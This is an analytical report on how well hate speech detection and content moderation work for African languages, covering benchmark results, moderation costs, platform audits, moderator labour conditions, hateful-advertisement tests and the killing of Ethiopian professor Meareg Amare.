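In HateDay, offensive tweets made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample. In the Kenyan and US samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Most benchmarks contain too few offensive tweets per hateful one to show how serious this confusion is. In AfriHate's Amharic data, for example, hateful tweets outnumber abusive ones.

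In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that models missed. Gender-based attacks were overrepresented in 7. Annotators were also more likely to have disagreed about the missed tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues then compared the targets that existing datasets cover with the targets in the random tweets. Detection was better where the targets matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. Twelve samples are too few to be conclusive, and the models differed between samples. Still, the result suggests that if much of the hate in ordinary posts is ethnic, a few hundred more Kinyarwanda tweets about ethnicity would help more than another few thousand about politics.

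### Do benchmarks at least pick the best model?

In NaijaHate, the models ranked in much the same order on every test set, so a developer who picked the best model on the selected tweets would also have had one of the best on random tweets. But the choice of model mattered more on random tweets. NaijaXLM-T beat AfriBERTa by only 9 points on the top-scored tweets, but scored almost three times as high on random ones.

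HateDay gives more reason to doubt benchmark scores. On existing Indonesian datasets, an open classifier scored 90.2% and Perspective 65.5%. On random Indonesian tweets, the open classifier scored 3.5% and Perspective 11.1%. The order probably reversed because the open classifier's training data resembled the existing datasets, and may have overlapped with them. Fine-tuned models may lead prompted ones on AfriHate for the same reason, although the small prompted models in HateDay did worse than Perspective on random tweets.

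### No representative test in Amharic, Hausa, Kinyarwanda or Swahili

No published study appears to have tested a hate speech detector on a representative sample of posts in any of these four languages. Arabic is the only AfriHate language with such a test. The best model, Perspective, had an average precision of 10.2% on HateDay's random sample of Arabic tweets, compared with 89.6% on short test cases written to check specific kinds of hate. The tweets came from the whole Arabic-speaking world, not just North Africa.

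The Nigerian results provide almost no evidence about Hausa. If 1.2% of NaijaHate's random tweets are in Hausa, as the language check suggests, the sample has about 360 Hausa tweets. If hate is as rare in those tweets as in the whole sample, the expected number of hateful ones is less than one.

For Swahili, the closest substitute for a random sample of posts labelled for hate speech is Koch and colleagues' random sample of Kenyan YouTube comments, but its labels are about gender. HateDay's Kenyan tweets are not a suitable substitute because Kenyan Twitter is mainly in English.

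*Analysis of the Ethiopic Twitter Dataset for Abusive Speech in Amharic* (2019) counts hateful and offensive keywords in a large collection of tweets and finds hateful keywords far more often than offensive ones, but these counts don't measure a detector's accuracy.

Kinyarwanda may be the hardest of the four to sample. Ajayi and colleagues found that language identification tools struggle with Reddit posts that mix languages, so a researcher who kept only posts labelled as Kinyarwanda could miss much of how people write online. Other tests have the same problem, and most contain no mixed-language text, according to Sabadin and colleagues.

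The amount of labelling required is another obstacle. At a prevalence of 0.16%, researchers would have to label 62,500 random posts to find 100 hateful ones, which would take 187,500 labels with three annotators per post. A random sample the size of AfriHate's Amharic set would contain about eight hateful tweets. Amharic is probably the easiest language to start with, because Ayele and colleagues have already collected 3.9 million Amharic tweets that could be randomly sampled.

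## How much human review would detection need?

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewers would have to read about 9,200 tweets a day to find 60% of the hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. A few dozen people could read that many. The estimate is for a mostly English-speaking community and a model trained on local tweets. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for Amharic, Hausa, Kinyarwanda or Swahili.

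The estimate assumes triage, in which a model ranks every new post by its hate score and reviewers read from the top of the list until their time runs out. They decide whether each post breaks the rules, and the platform then deletes it, shows it to fewer people or leaves it alone. Nobody reads the posts further down, so any hate among them stays up.

Reading more posts raises recall, but it costs more, and posts further down the list are less likely to be hateful. The share of posts a team can read is:

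p = (M × r × h) / (k × V)

M is the number of reviewers on duty each day, r is the number of posts each one reads per hour, h is the hours each one works per day, k is the number of people who check each post, and V is the number of posts per day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* uses this formula with 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three people per tweet. The table uses the same reading speed and hours for Nigerian Twitter, which had about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, with an assumed 0.16% of them hateful.

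| Tweets reviewed | Number per day | Hate found | Hateful tweets per 1,000 reviewed | Reviewers, one per tweet | Reviewers, three per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9,200 | 60% | 96 | 12 | 35 |
| Top 10% | 92,000 | 76% | 12 | 115 | 345 |
| Random 60% | 552,000 | 60% | 1.6 | 690 | 2,070 |

Ranking the tweets cuts the work by a factor of 60 compared with reading them at random, but the benefit shrinks quickly further down the list. Going from the top 1% to the top 10% means reading another 82,800 tweets a day to find about 240 more hateful ones, or one in every 350. That is less than twice the rate among random tweets, which is about one in 625. The recall figures are rough because the test sample had only 49 hateful tweets.

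Reviewers make mistakes too. If each one recognises 80% of the hate they read, a system with one reviewer per tweet would catch 48% of all hate instead of 60%. A majority vote among three reviewers would raise this to 54% if their mistakes are independent. The gain from adding reviewers is probably smaller in practice, because an ambiguous tweet is likely to confuse all three.

### What Twitter removed

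The same study audited how Twitter enforced its own rules. The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, the same period HateDay covers. They drew 45,000 original tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, 540,000 in total. They chose two-thirds at random and weighted the rest towards tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies or reposts. Three people labelled each tweet under Twitter's hateful conduct policy. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

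In the random samples for the eight languages, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were no longer available. That figure includes the 8.6% that came from accounts Twitter had suspended, but also individually deleted tweets, some of which users may have deleted themselves. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets.

Many harmless tweets disappear as well. After adjusting for other differences between tweets, the researchers found that hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Scam accounts are often new and automated, which could make them easier to catch, but most of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for signs of automation.

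Severity made no detectable difference to whether hateful tweets stayed online. Of 60 tweets that threatened or called for violence, 12 were no longer online, the same rate as for other hateful tweets. One tweet that remained called Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, a cockroach and threatened his soldiers with death. Hateful tweets with more early engagement weren't more likely to disappear either. With so few violent tweets, the audit could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points, so Twitter may have given them some priority.

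Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month into the five-month period. The researchers attribute most of the enforcement to the previous management, because platforms usually act within the first few weeks. That is plausible, but they checked the tweets only once, so they can't tell when each one was removed.

The study's supplement gives separate results for Kenya and Nigeria.

| Country | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Gone after five months | From suspended accounts | Scam tweets gone |
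|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 59 | 6 (10.2%) | 3 (5.1%) | 19 of 63 |
| Nigeria | 51 | 4 (7.8%) | 1 (2.0%) | 12 of 33 |
| India | 167 | 32 (19.2%) | 20 (12.0%) | 15 of 66 |
| United States | 52 | 8 (15.4%) | 5 (9.6%) | 27 of 30 |

Hateful tweets seem to have stayed up more often in Kenya and Nigeria than in the United States, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Three more removals would have brought Kenya level with the United States. Tweets of every kind were also about 5 percentage points less likely to disappear in Kenya, which is enough to explain the whole gap. The samples cover only users who gave a location in their profile, and English dominates Twitter in Kenya and Nigeria, so the results are weak evidence of how Twitter handled Swahili or Hausa.

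### Why not let software remove posts?

Current models make too many mistakes to remove posts without human review, although automatic removal would be cheaper and faster. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models trained on AfriHate for automatic removal, and the results on random tweets support their warning. Even at its best threshold, NaijaXLM-T could delete around 860 harmless Nigerian tweets a day and still leave about 920 hateful ones up. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found no language or country where the best model had both precision and recall above 50%.

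In the audit, GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly because the prompt's definition of hate included "subtle or implicit negativity", while the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement. A newer OpenAI model might do better with a prompt that defines hate more narrowly.

Automatically removing only posts that contain the most explicit phrases wouldn't be safe either. To check whether Twitter was deleting extreme hate within minutes, the researchers searched the full day of tweets for nine phrases such as "kill all jews" and "exterminate muslims". Only five of the 90 matches were real calls for violence, so a filter that deleted every match would have been wrong 94% of the time.

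The scores are still useful for triage. Perspective was the best supervised model in every language. Averaged over the eight languages, the top 3.2% of its scores contained about half of the hateful tweets. NaijaXLM-T did better on Nigerian tweets, with 60% of the hateful ones in its top 1%, although NaijaHate uses different labels.

### The cost of reviewing eight languages

The researchers then simulated how much hate a team of moderators could stop people from seeing. They ranked tweets by:

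S = hate score × log(1 + e)

Here e is the number of likes, replies and reposts in the first ten minutes. The ranking moves popular tweets up the list, and the logarithm keeps a few viral ones from dominating it. The researchers took the number of moderators for each language from a report Twitter published in 2023 and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech.

With that staffing, moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across the six languages with reported numbers. Exposure would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

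The table shows how much human review it would take to reach 80%. Costs cover only wages and are given as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | People per tweet | Moderators, eight languages | Cost, eight languages | Cost, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% | 8.2% |
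| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% | 2.7% |

Preventing exposure takes less human review because most hateful tweets get little attention. Two-thirds had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of total engagement. A platform can therefore reduce harm considerably by checking popular tweets first. This would do less to protect someone who is threatened in a reply that nobody else reads.

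The exposure figures are probably too optimistic. The simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes to choose which tweets to review, then counts that same engagement as prevented. Real moderators can prevent only what happens after they act. Early engagement predicts later engagement reasonably well but not perfectly, so a real team would need more people to achieve the same reduction.

### Is the limit money or technology?

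The study concludes that "persistent hate reflects resource allocation, not technical limits." It compares the costs with the largest fines regulators can impose. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, while preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost 1.3%. Even if the simulation is several times too optimistic, Twitter could have afforded far more moderation in English.

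The conclusion is much less certain for African languages. None of the eight languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, and the researchers considered only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset. The simulation also leaves out the Kenyan and Nigerian samples.

Even among these eight languages, detection was weaker for the non-European ones. In HateDay, the best models' average precision was 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Weaker detection increases the number of moderators needed. German needed about 1,000 moderators for a large reduction in exposure to hate speech, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar reduction, partly because there were many more Arabic tweets.

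Turkish may be the closest parallel to languages such as Amharic and Hausa, because Perspective doesn't officially support it either. Perspective was still the best model in the audit for Turkish, but its average precision was 2%, compared with 10% on the Kenyan tweets.

Nigeria supports the study's conclusion better. The 35 reviewers in the first table would cost about $1.2 million a year at $12 an hour, the rate Tonneau and colleagues paid their Nigerian annotators. That is about 0.02% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. The model behind the estimate was pretrained on unlabelled Nigerian tweets and needed only about 4,000 labelled tweets for fine-tuning. A large company could easily have paid for both the reviewers and the model.

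The Nigerian example also shows that the limits set by money and technology are connected. NaijaXLM-T ranks Nigerian tweets far better than Perspective does, mostly because of local data and labels, which platforms could also buy for Amharic or Hausa. Until they do, extra reviewers would find much less hate, because a model that ranks badly leaves them reading mostly harmless posts. In the extreme case of a random ranking, finding 60% of the hate on Nigerian Twitter would take 2,070 reviewers instead of 35.

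Even a good ranking is of little use unless reviewers understand the posts. A Nigerian team would need speakers of Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo and Pidgin as well as English.

### Using a detector without removing anything

A detector's mistakes matter less if they lead to a video in someone's feed instead of a deleted post. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* tested such videos in Nigeria with 73,136 X users, selected using NaijaXLM-T because they had engaged with ethnic hate at least twice.

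The researchers grouped users who often mentioned one another and randomly assigned most members of each group to the same condition. Half of all the users were eligible to see a 42-second video advertisement over 20 weeks from November 2023. In it, seven Nigerian singers, actors and comedians from several ethnic groups ask viewers to "stop posting hate to other ethnic groups" and warn that it contributes to violence.

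Users assigned to the video made 2.5% fewer hateful posts and reposts than the control group. X showed the video to only 45.8% of them, so the estimated reduction among people who received it is larger, at 5.5%. The reduction was clearest among people who had posted relatively little hate before. Among the half who had posted more, it was 1.9% and not statistically significant.

Total posting fell by 4.6%, so hate didn't clearly fall as a share of what people posted. The video may have persuaded some people to be kinder, or the repeated ads may have led them to use X less. Showing the control group an unrelated video would have helped separate these explanations, but the control group received no ads from the campaign.

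The study also reports that about 75% of the reduction lasted for another four months. To estimate this, the researchers measured how much of any change in a user's posting, whatever its cause, carried over into the later period, and assumed that changes due to the video lasted equally well. They didn't get the figure by comparing the two groups after the campaign. People's habits tend to persist, so this method could give a high figure even if the video's effect faded quickly.

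The largest reported effect is on 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants often shared. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the video, participants shared its hateful posts 2.9% less. Other users shared them 2.1% less, but that result was not statistically significant. The researchers extrapolate from this to a drop of about 53% at the exposure levels in the experiment. That estimate is fragile, because the drop per percentage point shrank to less than 1% and was no longer significant when they gave more weight to people who had shared more hateful posts.

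The campaign cost about $7,500 a month, or $3,000 for each percentage-point reduction in hate speech. The researchers put conventional moderation in Nigeria at roughly $10,000 per point, but they had to guess X's spending there and use a removal rate from Facebook. The comparison also favours the campaign, because its 2.5% reduction was only among users assigned to the video, not in all Nigerian hate speech. Triage with NaijaXLM-T and 35 reviewers would cost about $1,700 per point, if the reviewers recognised all the hate speech they read and X removed it. The main advantage of a campaign is that an outside organisation can pay for it without waiting for the platform to hire anyone.

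## How do platforms moderate these languages?

Meta and TikTok use both software and human reviewers for some African languages, but outsiders have few ways to check how well either works. In 2026 Meta began moving much of its human review to language models. The best outside evidence comes from interviews with moderators, small surveys of users, and tests in which Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X accepted almost every hateful ad that campaigners submitted.

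### Which languages the companies cover

Meta was slow to build detection for Ethiopia. Media Matters, citing Vice News, reports that an internal audit in 2020 found no automated hate speech detection for Amharic or Oromo, the country's two largest languages. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook sorted countries into tiers that determined how much moderation they got around elections. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 said in a 2022 statement, *Kenya*, that some countries had no hate speech classifier as a result.

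By June 2022, Facebook had said that it could automatically identify hate speech in Amharic and had hired more Amharic speakers. Global Witness, a London-based campaign group, set out to test this in its investigation *'Now is the time to kill'*. In July 2022, Meta said it had "dedicated teams of Swahili speakers and proactive detection technology" for Kenya, according to WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*. Neither statement covers Hausa or Kinyarwanda or gives an error rate.

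Meta has consistently refused to say how many moderators it has in countries where English isn't the main language, according to WHYY. Twitter published moderator numbers by language in 2023, so it is possible for a large platform to release them. Meta did disclose that it acted on more than 37,000 pieces of content in Kenya for hate speech in the six months to 30 April 2022. Calculating recall from that figure would require an estimate of how much hate speech there was, and calculating precision would require a count of the mistakes. Meta's published precision figures combine all countries, so they don't give the precision for Kenya.

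In March 2026 Meta's moderation supported 80 languages, according to Briefly's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. Even if half of those were African, they would make up 2% of the continent's languages.

A language can also count as "supported" when moderators read its posts only in translation. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, compared the moderation of Swahili, Tamil, Quechua (a group of South American languages) and Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of north-west Africa). A representative of one social media company told them that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Some Tamil moderators reviewed posts in English translation without knowing the original language. A platform could support Hausa in this way without anyone who knows Hausa reading the posts.

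TikTok told Global Witness in 2023 that its moderators spoke more than 70 languages and dialects, including Zulu, Xhosa, Sesotho and Afrikaans. It also said that more than 40,000 people worked on safety worldwide, but that total doesn't show how many could read Zulu.

Neither X nor Google, which owns YouTube, responded to Global Witness that year. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company dismantled much of its trust and safety operation, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The audit that found that at most 20.4% of hateful tweets were removed probably reflects the larger team Twitter had before the purchase, so it may overstate the share X removes now.

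### Meta's move to language models

Meta scaled back much of its proactive moderation in 2025, so it searches for fewer violations itself and depends more on users to report them. In March 2026 it announced a plan to use fewer outside moderation companies and more tools built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Meta expected the change to take a few years.

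AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta aims to have AI do more than 90% of review for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The plan covers advertisements as well as posts. In May, Meta also announced 8,000 job cuts, including some on the teams that deal with harmful content.

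Meta says its new systems can handle the languages used by 98% of people online. About six billion people use the internet, so the other 2% would be roughly 120 million people, many of whom probably speak smaller African and Asian languages. The 98% figure also doesn't show how accurately the systems handle the languages they cover. In AfriGuard's tests on African languages, accuracy varied widely between models.

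Some Meta employees say the change is going badly. They told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rule (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

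Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. The systems could still do worse in a single language. If a language accounts for 1% of decisions, its error rate could triple and the overall rate could still fall by 13%, as long as error rates in the other languages fell by slightly more than that. Meta's promise to switch only where the new systems do better would therefore protect Amharic speakers only if Meta tests Amharic separately.

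The effect probably depends on what moderation each language had before. For a language with no moderators and no classifier, even a mediocre language model could be an improvement. Swahili speakers have more to lose, because Meta's Swahili moderators have worked for outside companies, which Meta now plans to use less.

### Three ways to moderate Swahili

Elswah identified three approaches to moderating Swahili content in her 2024 study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington. She interviewed 23 people, including 14 current or former Swahili moderators in Kenya, and surveyed 143 social media users in Kenya and Tanzania.

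Meta applies the same rules to everyone. Its Swahili moderators in Nairobi also had to review English posts from around the world, including Norway, the United States and South Africa. This took up the time of people hired partly because they could read Swahili, and they might not know the politics and slang of the countries the posts came from.

Company representatives told Elswah and colleagues that uniform rules are easier to apply to billions of posts and help companies resist governments that want to silence critics. YouTube and X also use uniform rules. But moderators working in Quechua found that a list of offensive terms translated from English through Spanish contained words and ideas that meant nothing in Quechua.

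TikTok changes some rules by country. Khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, is a legal cash crop in Kenya but banned in Tanzania, so moderators allowed videos of it from Kenya and marked those from Tanzania as drug content. Although these moderators reviewed only posts from East Africa, nearly all were Kenyan, and only a few had family ties to Tanzania. When a Tanzanian phrase confused them, they could ask a quality analyst, who was usually Kenyan too. One former moderator described being told to decide anyway and discuss it later in training, then losing marks when the decision was wrong.

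Such mistakes can spread to the software, because companies train automated systems on moderators' decisions. If Kenyan moderators regularly misread a Tanzanian expression, a classifier trained on their decisions will learn the same error.

Local rules can also restrict speech that a uniform policy would allow. A TikTok moderator for Arabic said a video of a woman in short sleeves would stay up if it came from Tunisia but not if it came from a Gulf country. The same approach could lead a platform to remove posts about gay rights or women's rights where local norms are hostile to those rights. Moderators also told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which interpretation applied in which country.

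JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site founded in 2006, assigns moderators to posts from their own countries, so Rwandans review posts from Rwanda. Software removes spam, insults and posts that several users have reported, and a moderator then makes the final decision on the reported posts. A member of the team told Elswah that government officials often demand removals, and that moderators who know the local context can recognise the reason and refuse.

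Many of Elswah's interviewees praised JamiiForums for moderating fairly. Nobody has published its error rate, so its reputation is the main evidence that the approach works. The site has about three million daily users, and a much larger platform would need far more moderators to copy the approach. A big company could still adopt the cheapest part of it by hiring some Tanzanians to review Tanzanian posts.

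### What users said

About 70% of the people in the Swahili survey had reported a post at least once. Of the 107 who answered a question about the result, 46% said the platform took action, such as removing the post or adding a warning. The rest were split fairly evenly between those who said nothing happened and those who didn't know.

The 46% doesn't measure how well platforms remove Swahili hate speech, because people could have reported anything, including spam and fake accounts, in any language and on any platform. Some of the reported posts may have broken no rule, so platforms may have been right to leave them up. The 107 people also weren't a random sample, because the survey recruited frequent social media users online and paid them $10 each, and about two-thirds of them were in Kenya. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

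Elswah and colleagues combined this survey with similar ones for the other three languages, for a total of 562 people. The table shows the share who said a platform had removed or restricted their content, the share concerned about hate speech, and the share concerned about removals.

| Language | Had content removed or restricted | Concerned about hate speech | Concerned about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
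| Swahili | 22% | 76% | 50% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% | 77% | 62% |
| Quechua | 42% | 77% | 69% |
| Tamil | 58% | 82% | 78% |

Concern about hate speech was high in all four groups, but users' experiences of having posts removed varied a lot. Swahili users reported the fewest removals and often thought they had broken a rule. Tamil users more often suspected that the platform wanted to silence them, and Maghrebi Arabic users complained about removals of posts on the war in Gaza.

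A low removal rate could mean that platforms make fewer mistakes in Swahili or that they check it less. The survey doesn't show which is true because it didn't establish whether each removal was justified. Among Quechua speakers, some switched from Spanish to Quechua because they found that moderators left it alone, yet 42% of the group had lost content. Many of them also post in Spanish, so that figure is weak evidence of how platforms moderate Quechua posts. The Swahili figure may have the same problem, since many Kenyans and Tanzanians also post in English.

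### When reporting doesn't work

Some users get a response only through a personal contact. A Tanzanian creator told Elswah that she had repeatedly reported a Swahili Facebook account impersonating a relative, but it was still up a month later. She then contacted a Meta employee, who asked her to email him, and the account was gone within two hours.

People without such contacts sometimes turn to civil society organisations. Platforms give some of these organisations "trusted partner" status, which lets them send urgent cases directly to staff, and a few run public helplines. Elswah and colleagues found people using this route in East Africa and the Maghreb but note that many countries have no such network. Advocates also complained that companies responded slowly or not at all. Job cuts at the companies could make this worse, because partners depend on specific employees to answer.

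Some users ask their friends to report the same post or account at once. Mass reporting can draw attention to real abuse, but people also use it to silence others. This misuse is a particular risk on sites that automatically hide a post after several reports, as JamiiForums does, though a moderator there can restore the post.

allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), an opinion article from the Addis Standard, complains that in Ethiopia, TikTok routinely answers reports of explicit calls for violence with "No violation found." It also cites Institute for Strategic Dialogue research that found people evade TikTok's filters by mixing English words with Ethiopic script or using coded local terms. The article gives no figure for how often reports fail, so it is weak evidence about TikTok's overall record. The evasion is plausible, though, because researchers' language identification tools also have trouble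 with mixed-language posts.

### Outsourced work in Nairobi

Most moderators of Swahili content work for contractors. Elswah identified two in Nairobi: Sama, which moderated for Meta, and Majorel, which moderates for TikTok and briefly did so for Meta. The French company Teleperformance has since bought Majorel. Kenya attracts this work because many young people there speak English and will accept low wages, and because companies can fairly easily bring in workers from other African countries.

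Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each item. Reviewing fewer items can reduce their pay. Some told Elswah that they looked at only part of an item before deciding, and that they had no time to research unfamiliar content.

The estimates of how many reviewers Nigerian Twitter would need assume that each reviewer checks 800 tweets a day, which is within this range. Reading a tweet takes less time than watching a video, so this pace may be realistic. But if reviewers have to guess at unfamiliar slang to keep up, they will miss some of the hateful tweets that a good ranking shows them.

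The work is also distressing. Several moderators didn't know what the job involved when they applied, and some thought they would be creating content. Training lasted about two weeks and used milder examples than the violence and child abuse they later had to watch. They had one hour of break time for lunch, the toilet and recovering from what they had watched. Some avoided counselling because it would put them behind on their targets. Contractors told them not to discuss the work with family or friends.

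One former moderator said the money was "a bit good" and that she stayed because other jobs were scarce. Exhausted moderators who can't afford to leave probably make more mistakes, but neither study measured their accuracy. The researchers recommend judging moderators on accuracy instead of volume, which would also produce better labels for training software.

Labour disputes have also disrupted the work. Sama began moderating for Meta in 2019 and stopped in January 2023 after international criticism of how it treated moderators. More than 180 people lost their jobs, and some sued Sama and Meta. Majorel took over but recruited new staff instead of hiring the former Sama moderators, and the plaintiffs added Majorel to their lawsuit. Meta's arrangement with Majorel later ended. Moderators believe the work moved to Ghana, but Elswah found no official confirmation.

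Meta probably lost expertise each time it changed contractors. Kenyan moderators described learning Tanzanian and Congolese Swahili gradually on the job, and new recruits would have had to learn them from scratch. In 2023 moderators in Kenya formed a union, which has more than 150 members. Better conditions could help experienced moderators stay, but Meta's move to language models may leave fewer moderation jobs.

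### Tests with hateful advertisements

Global Witness has tested platforms' moderation by submitting real examples of hate speech as advertisements. Its researchers schedule the ads for a future date, record whether the platform approves them, and delete them before anyone can see them.

For the Ethiopian test in June 2022, the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen collected 12 of the worst examples of Amharic hate speech he could find on Facebook. They targeted the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans equally, and several amounted to calls for genocide. Facebook approved all 12. Meta replied that it shouldn't have approved them, that it had invested heavily in Ethiopia and that "both machines and people make mistakes". A week later Global Witness submitted two more, which Facebook approved within hours. Meta's moderation during the Ethiopian war later became the subject of a lawsuit in Kenya.

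The Kenyan test, run shortly before the August 2022 election, used ten ads in Swahili and ten in English that called for rape, beheading and other ethnic violence. Facebook immediately approved 17, including all the Swahili ones, according to Nation Africa's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*. It rejected three English ads for bad grammar and profanity, then approved them after the researchers corrected the grammar and removed the swear words but kept the calls for violence. After Meta published a blog post about its preparations for the election, Global Witness resubmitted one ad in each language, and Facebook approved both again.

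The group ran two more tests in South Africa with the Legal Resources Centre, a public interest law firm. The first, reported in Global Witness' *We need to kill them*, used ads containing hate speech against migrants. The second used ads that abused women journalists. The table counts each translation as a separate ad and leaves out the ads the group resubmitted in Ethiopia and Kenya.

| Test | Languages | Platform | Ads submitted | Ads accepted |
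|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, June 2022 | Amharic | Facebook | 12 | 12 |
| Kenya, mid-2022 | English, Swahili | Facebook | 20 | 17, then 20 after edits |
| South Africa, June 2023 | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | Facebook | 38 | 36 |
| | | TikTok | 38 | 38 |
| | | YouTube | 38 | 38 |
| South Africa, December 2023 | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | Facebook | 40 | 40 |
| | | TikTok | 40 | 40 |
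| | | YouTube | 40 | 40, of which 21 restricted |
| | | X | 40 | 38 |

The samples are small, but results this one-sided are unlikely to be bad luck. If Facebook's review caught one in four ads like the Amharic ones, all 12 would get through only about 3% of the time.

X's result is less certain than the others because its system marked the ads as "scheduled" rather than approved. X halted two of them after the researchers published three unrelated ads, which seemed to trigger a review. Global Witness counted the remaining 38 as approved, but X might have checked them again before they ran.

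The tests provide little evidence that platforms do worse in African languages than in English, because the platforms also approved nearly all the English ads. The clearest sign of a gap is one ad that Facebook rejected in English and Afrikaans but approved in Xhosa and Zulu.

Facebook's ordinary moderation did better than its ad review on Global Witness's 12 Ethiopian examples, probably because users had already reported all 12 as posts. Facebook had removed seven of them. This is evidence against Global Witness's argument that Facebook must be even worse at detecting hate in ordinary posts than in ads, which Facebook says it holds to a stricter standard. The format may also have mattered, because the Amharic ads were images of text and Facebook's software had to read the Ethiopic script before it could classify the words. Still, Facebook approved ads with wording it had already removed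 from posts, and it might have caught these by matching them against known violations.

Evidence from ordinary posts is less systematic. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation reviewed more than 130 TikTok videos from 33 accounts before the Kenyan election and found ethnic hate speech among them, according to African Business' *Kenya* (2022). The videos had more than four million views. Mozilla chose videos that looked suspicious, so its review can't be used to estimate what share of hate speech TikTok missed.

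TikTok said of the December 2023 result that its software had correctly flagged the ads and a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. If that is true, TikTok could already detect this kind of abuse in Xhosa and Zulu, and better classifiers wouldn't have helped. Nobody outside TikTok has confirmed this explanation, but it fits what moderators in Nairobi said about having to decide in seconds.

Meta executive Nick Clegg later wrote that pressure from the Kenyan test had helped the company's teams improve the AI systems they used alongside human review, according to Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022). Foxglove, a legal non-profit, had worked with Global Witness on the test. Clegg also said that Meta had removed thousands of pieces of hate speech during the election, but the company wouldn't say how much had appeared.

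None of these tests included harmless ads about ethnicity or migration, so they can't show how often the same systems block legitimate messages.

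## What harm has followed, and who is held responsible?

The death of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia, is probably the best-documented one linked to online hate in these languages. A group of men shot him outside his home in November 2021, about three weeks after Facebook posts accused him of helping to massacre people. His son had reported the posts. A Kenyan judge ruled in 2025 that a lawsuit over Meta's role could go ahead, but no court has decided whether the company shares responsibility.

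### The war and the posts

War broke out on 4 November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the forces of Tigray, a northern region led by the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). It spread to the neighbouring Amhara and Afar regions and lasted until November 2022. By one estimate, as many as 600,000 civilians died. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) gives the fullest account of Facebook's role in the war, based on interviews, leaked company documents and letters from Meta.

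Many Facebook posts treated Tigrayan civilians as if they were TPLF fighters. People used "junta" and "daytime hyenas", insults aimed at the TPLF, for Tigrayans in general. In July 2021 the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that users shared more than 8,000 times. The post was still on Facebook in October 2023. An activist with more than 120,000 followers wrote that the war was with "those you grew up with". Facebook removed that post, but only after nearly 900 shares.

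Meareg taught at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. The table lists what happened to him and the kind of evidence for each event.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2021 | A page called "BDU Staff", with over 50,000 followers, posts his photo and says he is hiding at the university after carrying out "abuses" | Screenshot |
| 10 October | A second post names his neighbourhood and accuses him of massacres, theft and helping the TPLF | Press reports of the lawsuit |
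| From 14 October | His son, Abrham Meareg, repeatedly reports the posts to Facebook | Abrham's account |
| 3 November | Men follow Meareg home from the university and shoot him | The lawsuit and his family |
| 11 November | Facebook first responds to the reports | Abrham's account |
| December 2022 | One of the posts is still circulating until this month | Abrham's account |

Meta could confirm or correct the dates of the reports from its own records, but it has declined to discuss the allegations while the lawsuit continues. Accounts also differ on how precisely the posts located Meareg. Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*, writes that people published his home address, whereas Amnesty International describes a post naming only his neighbourhood.

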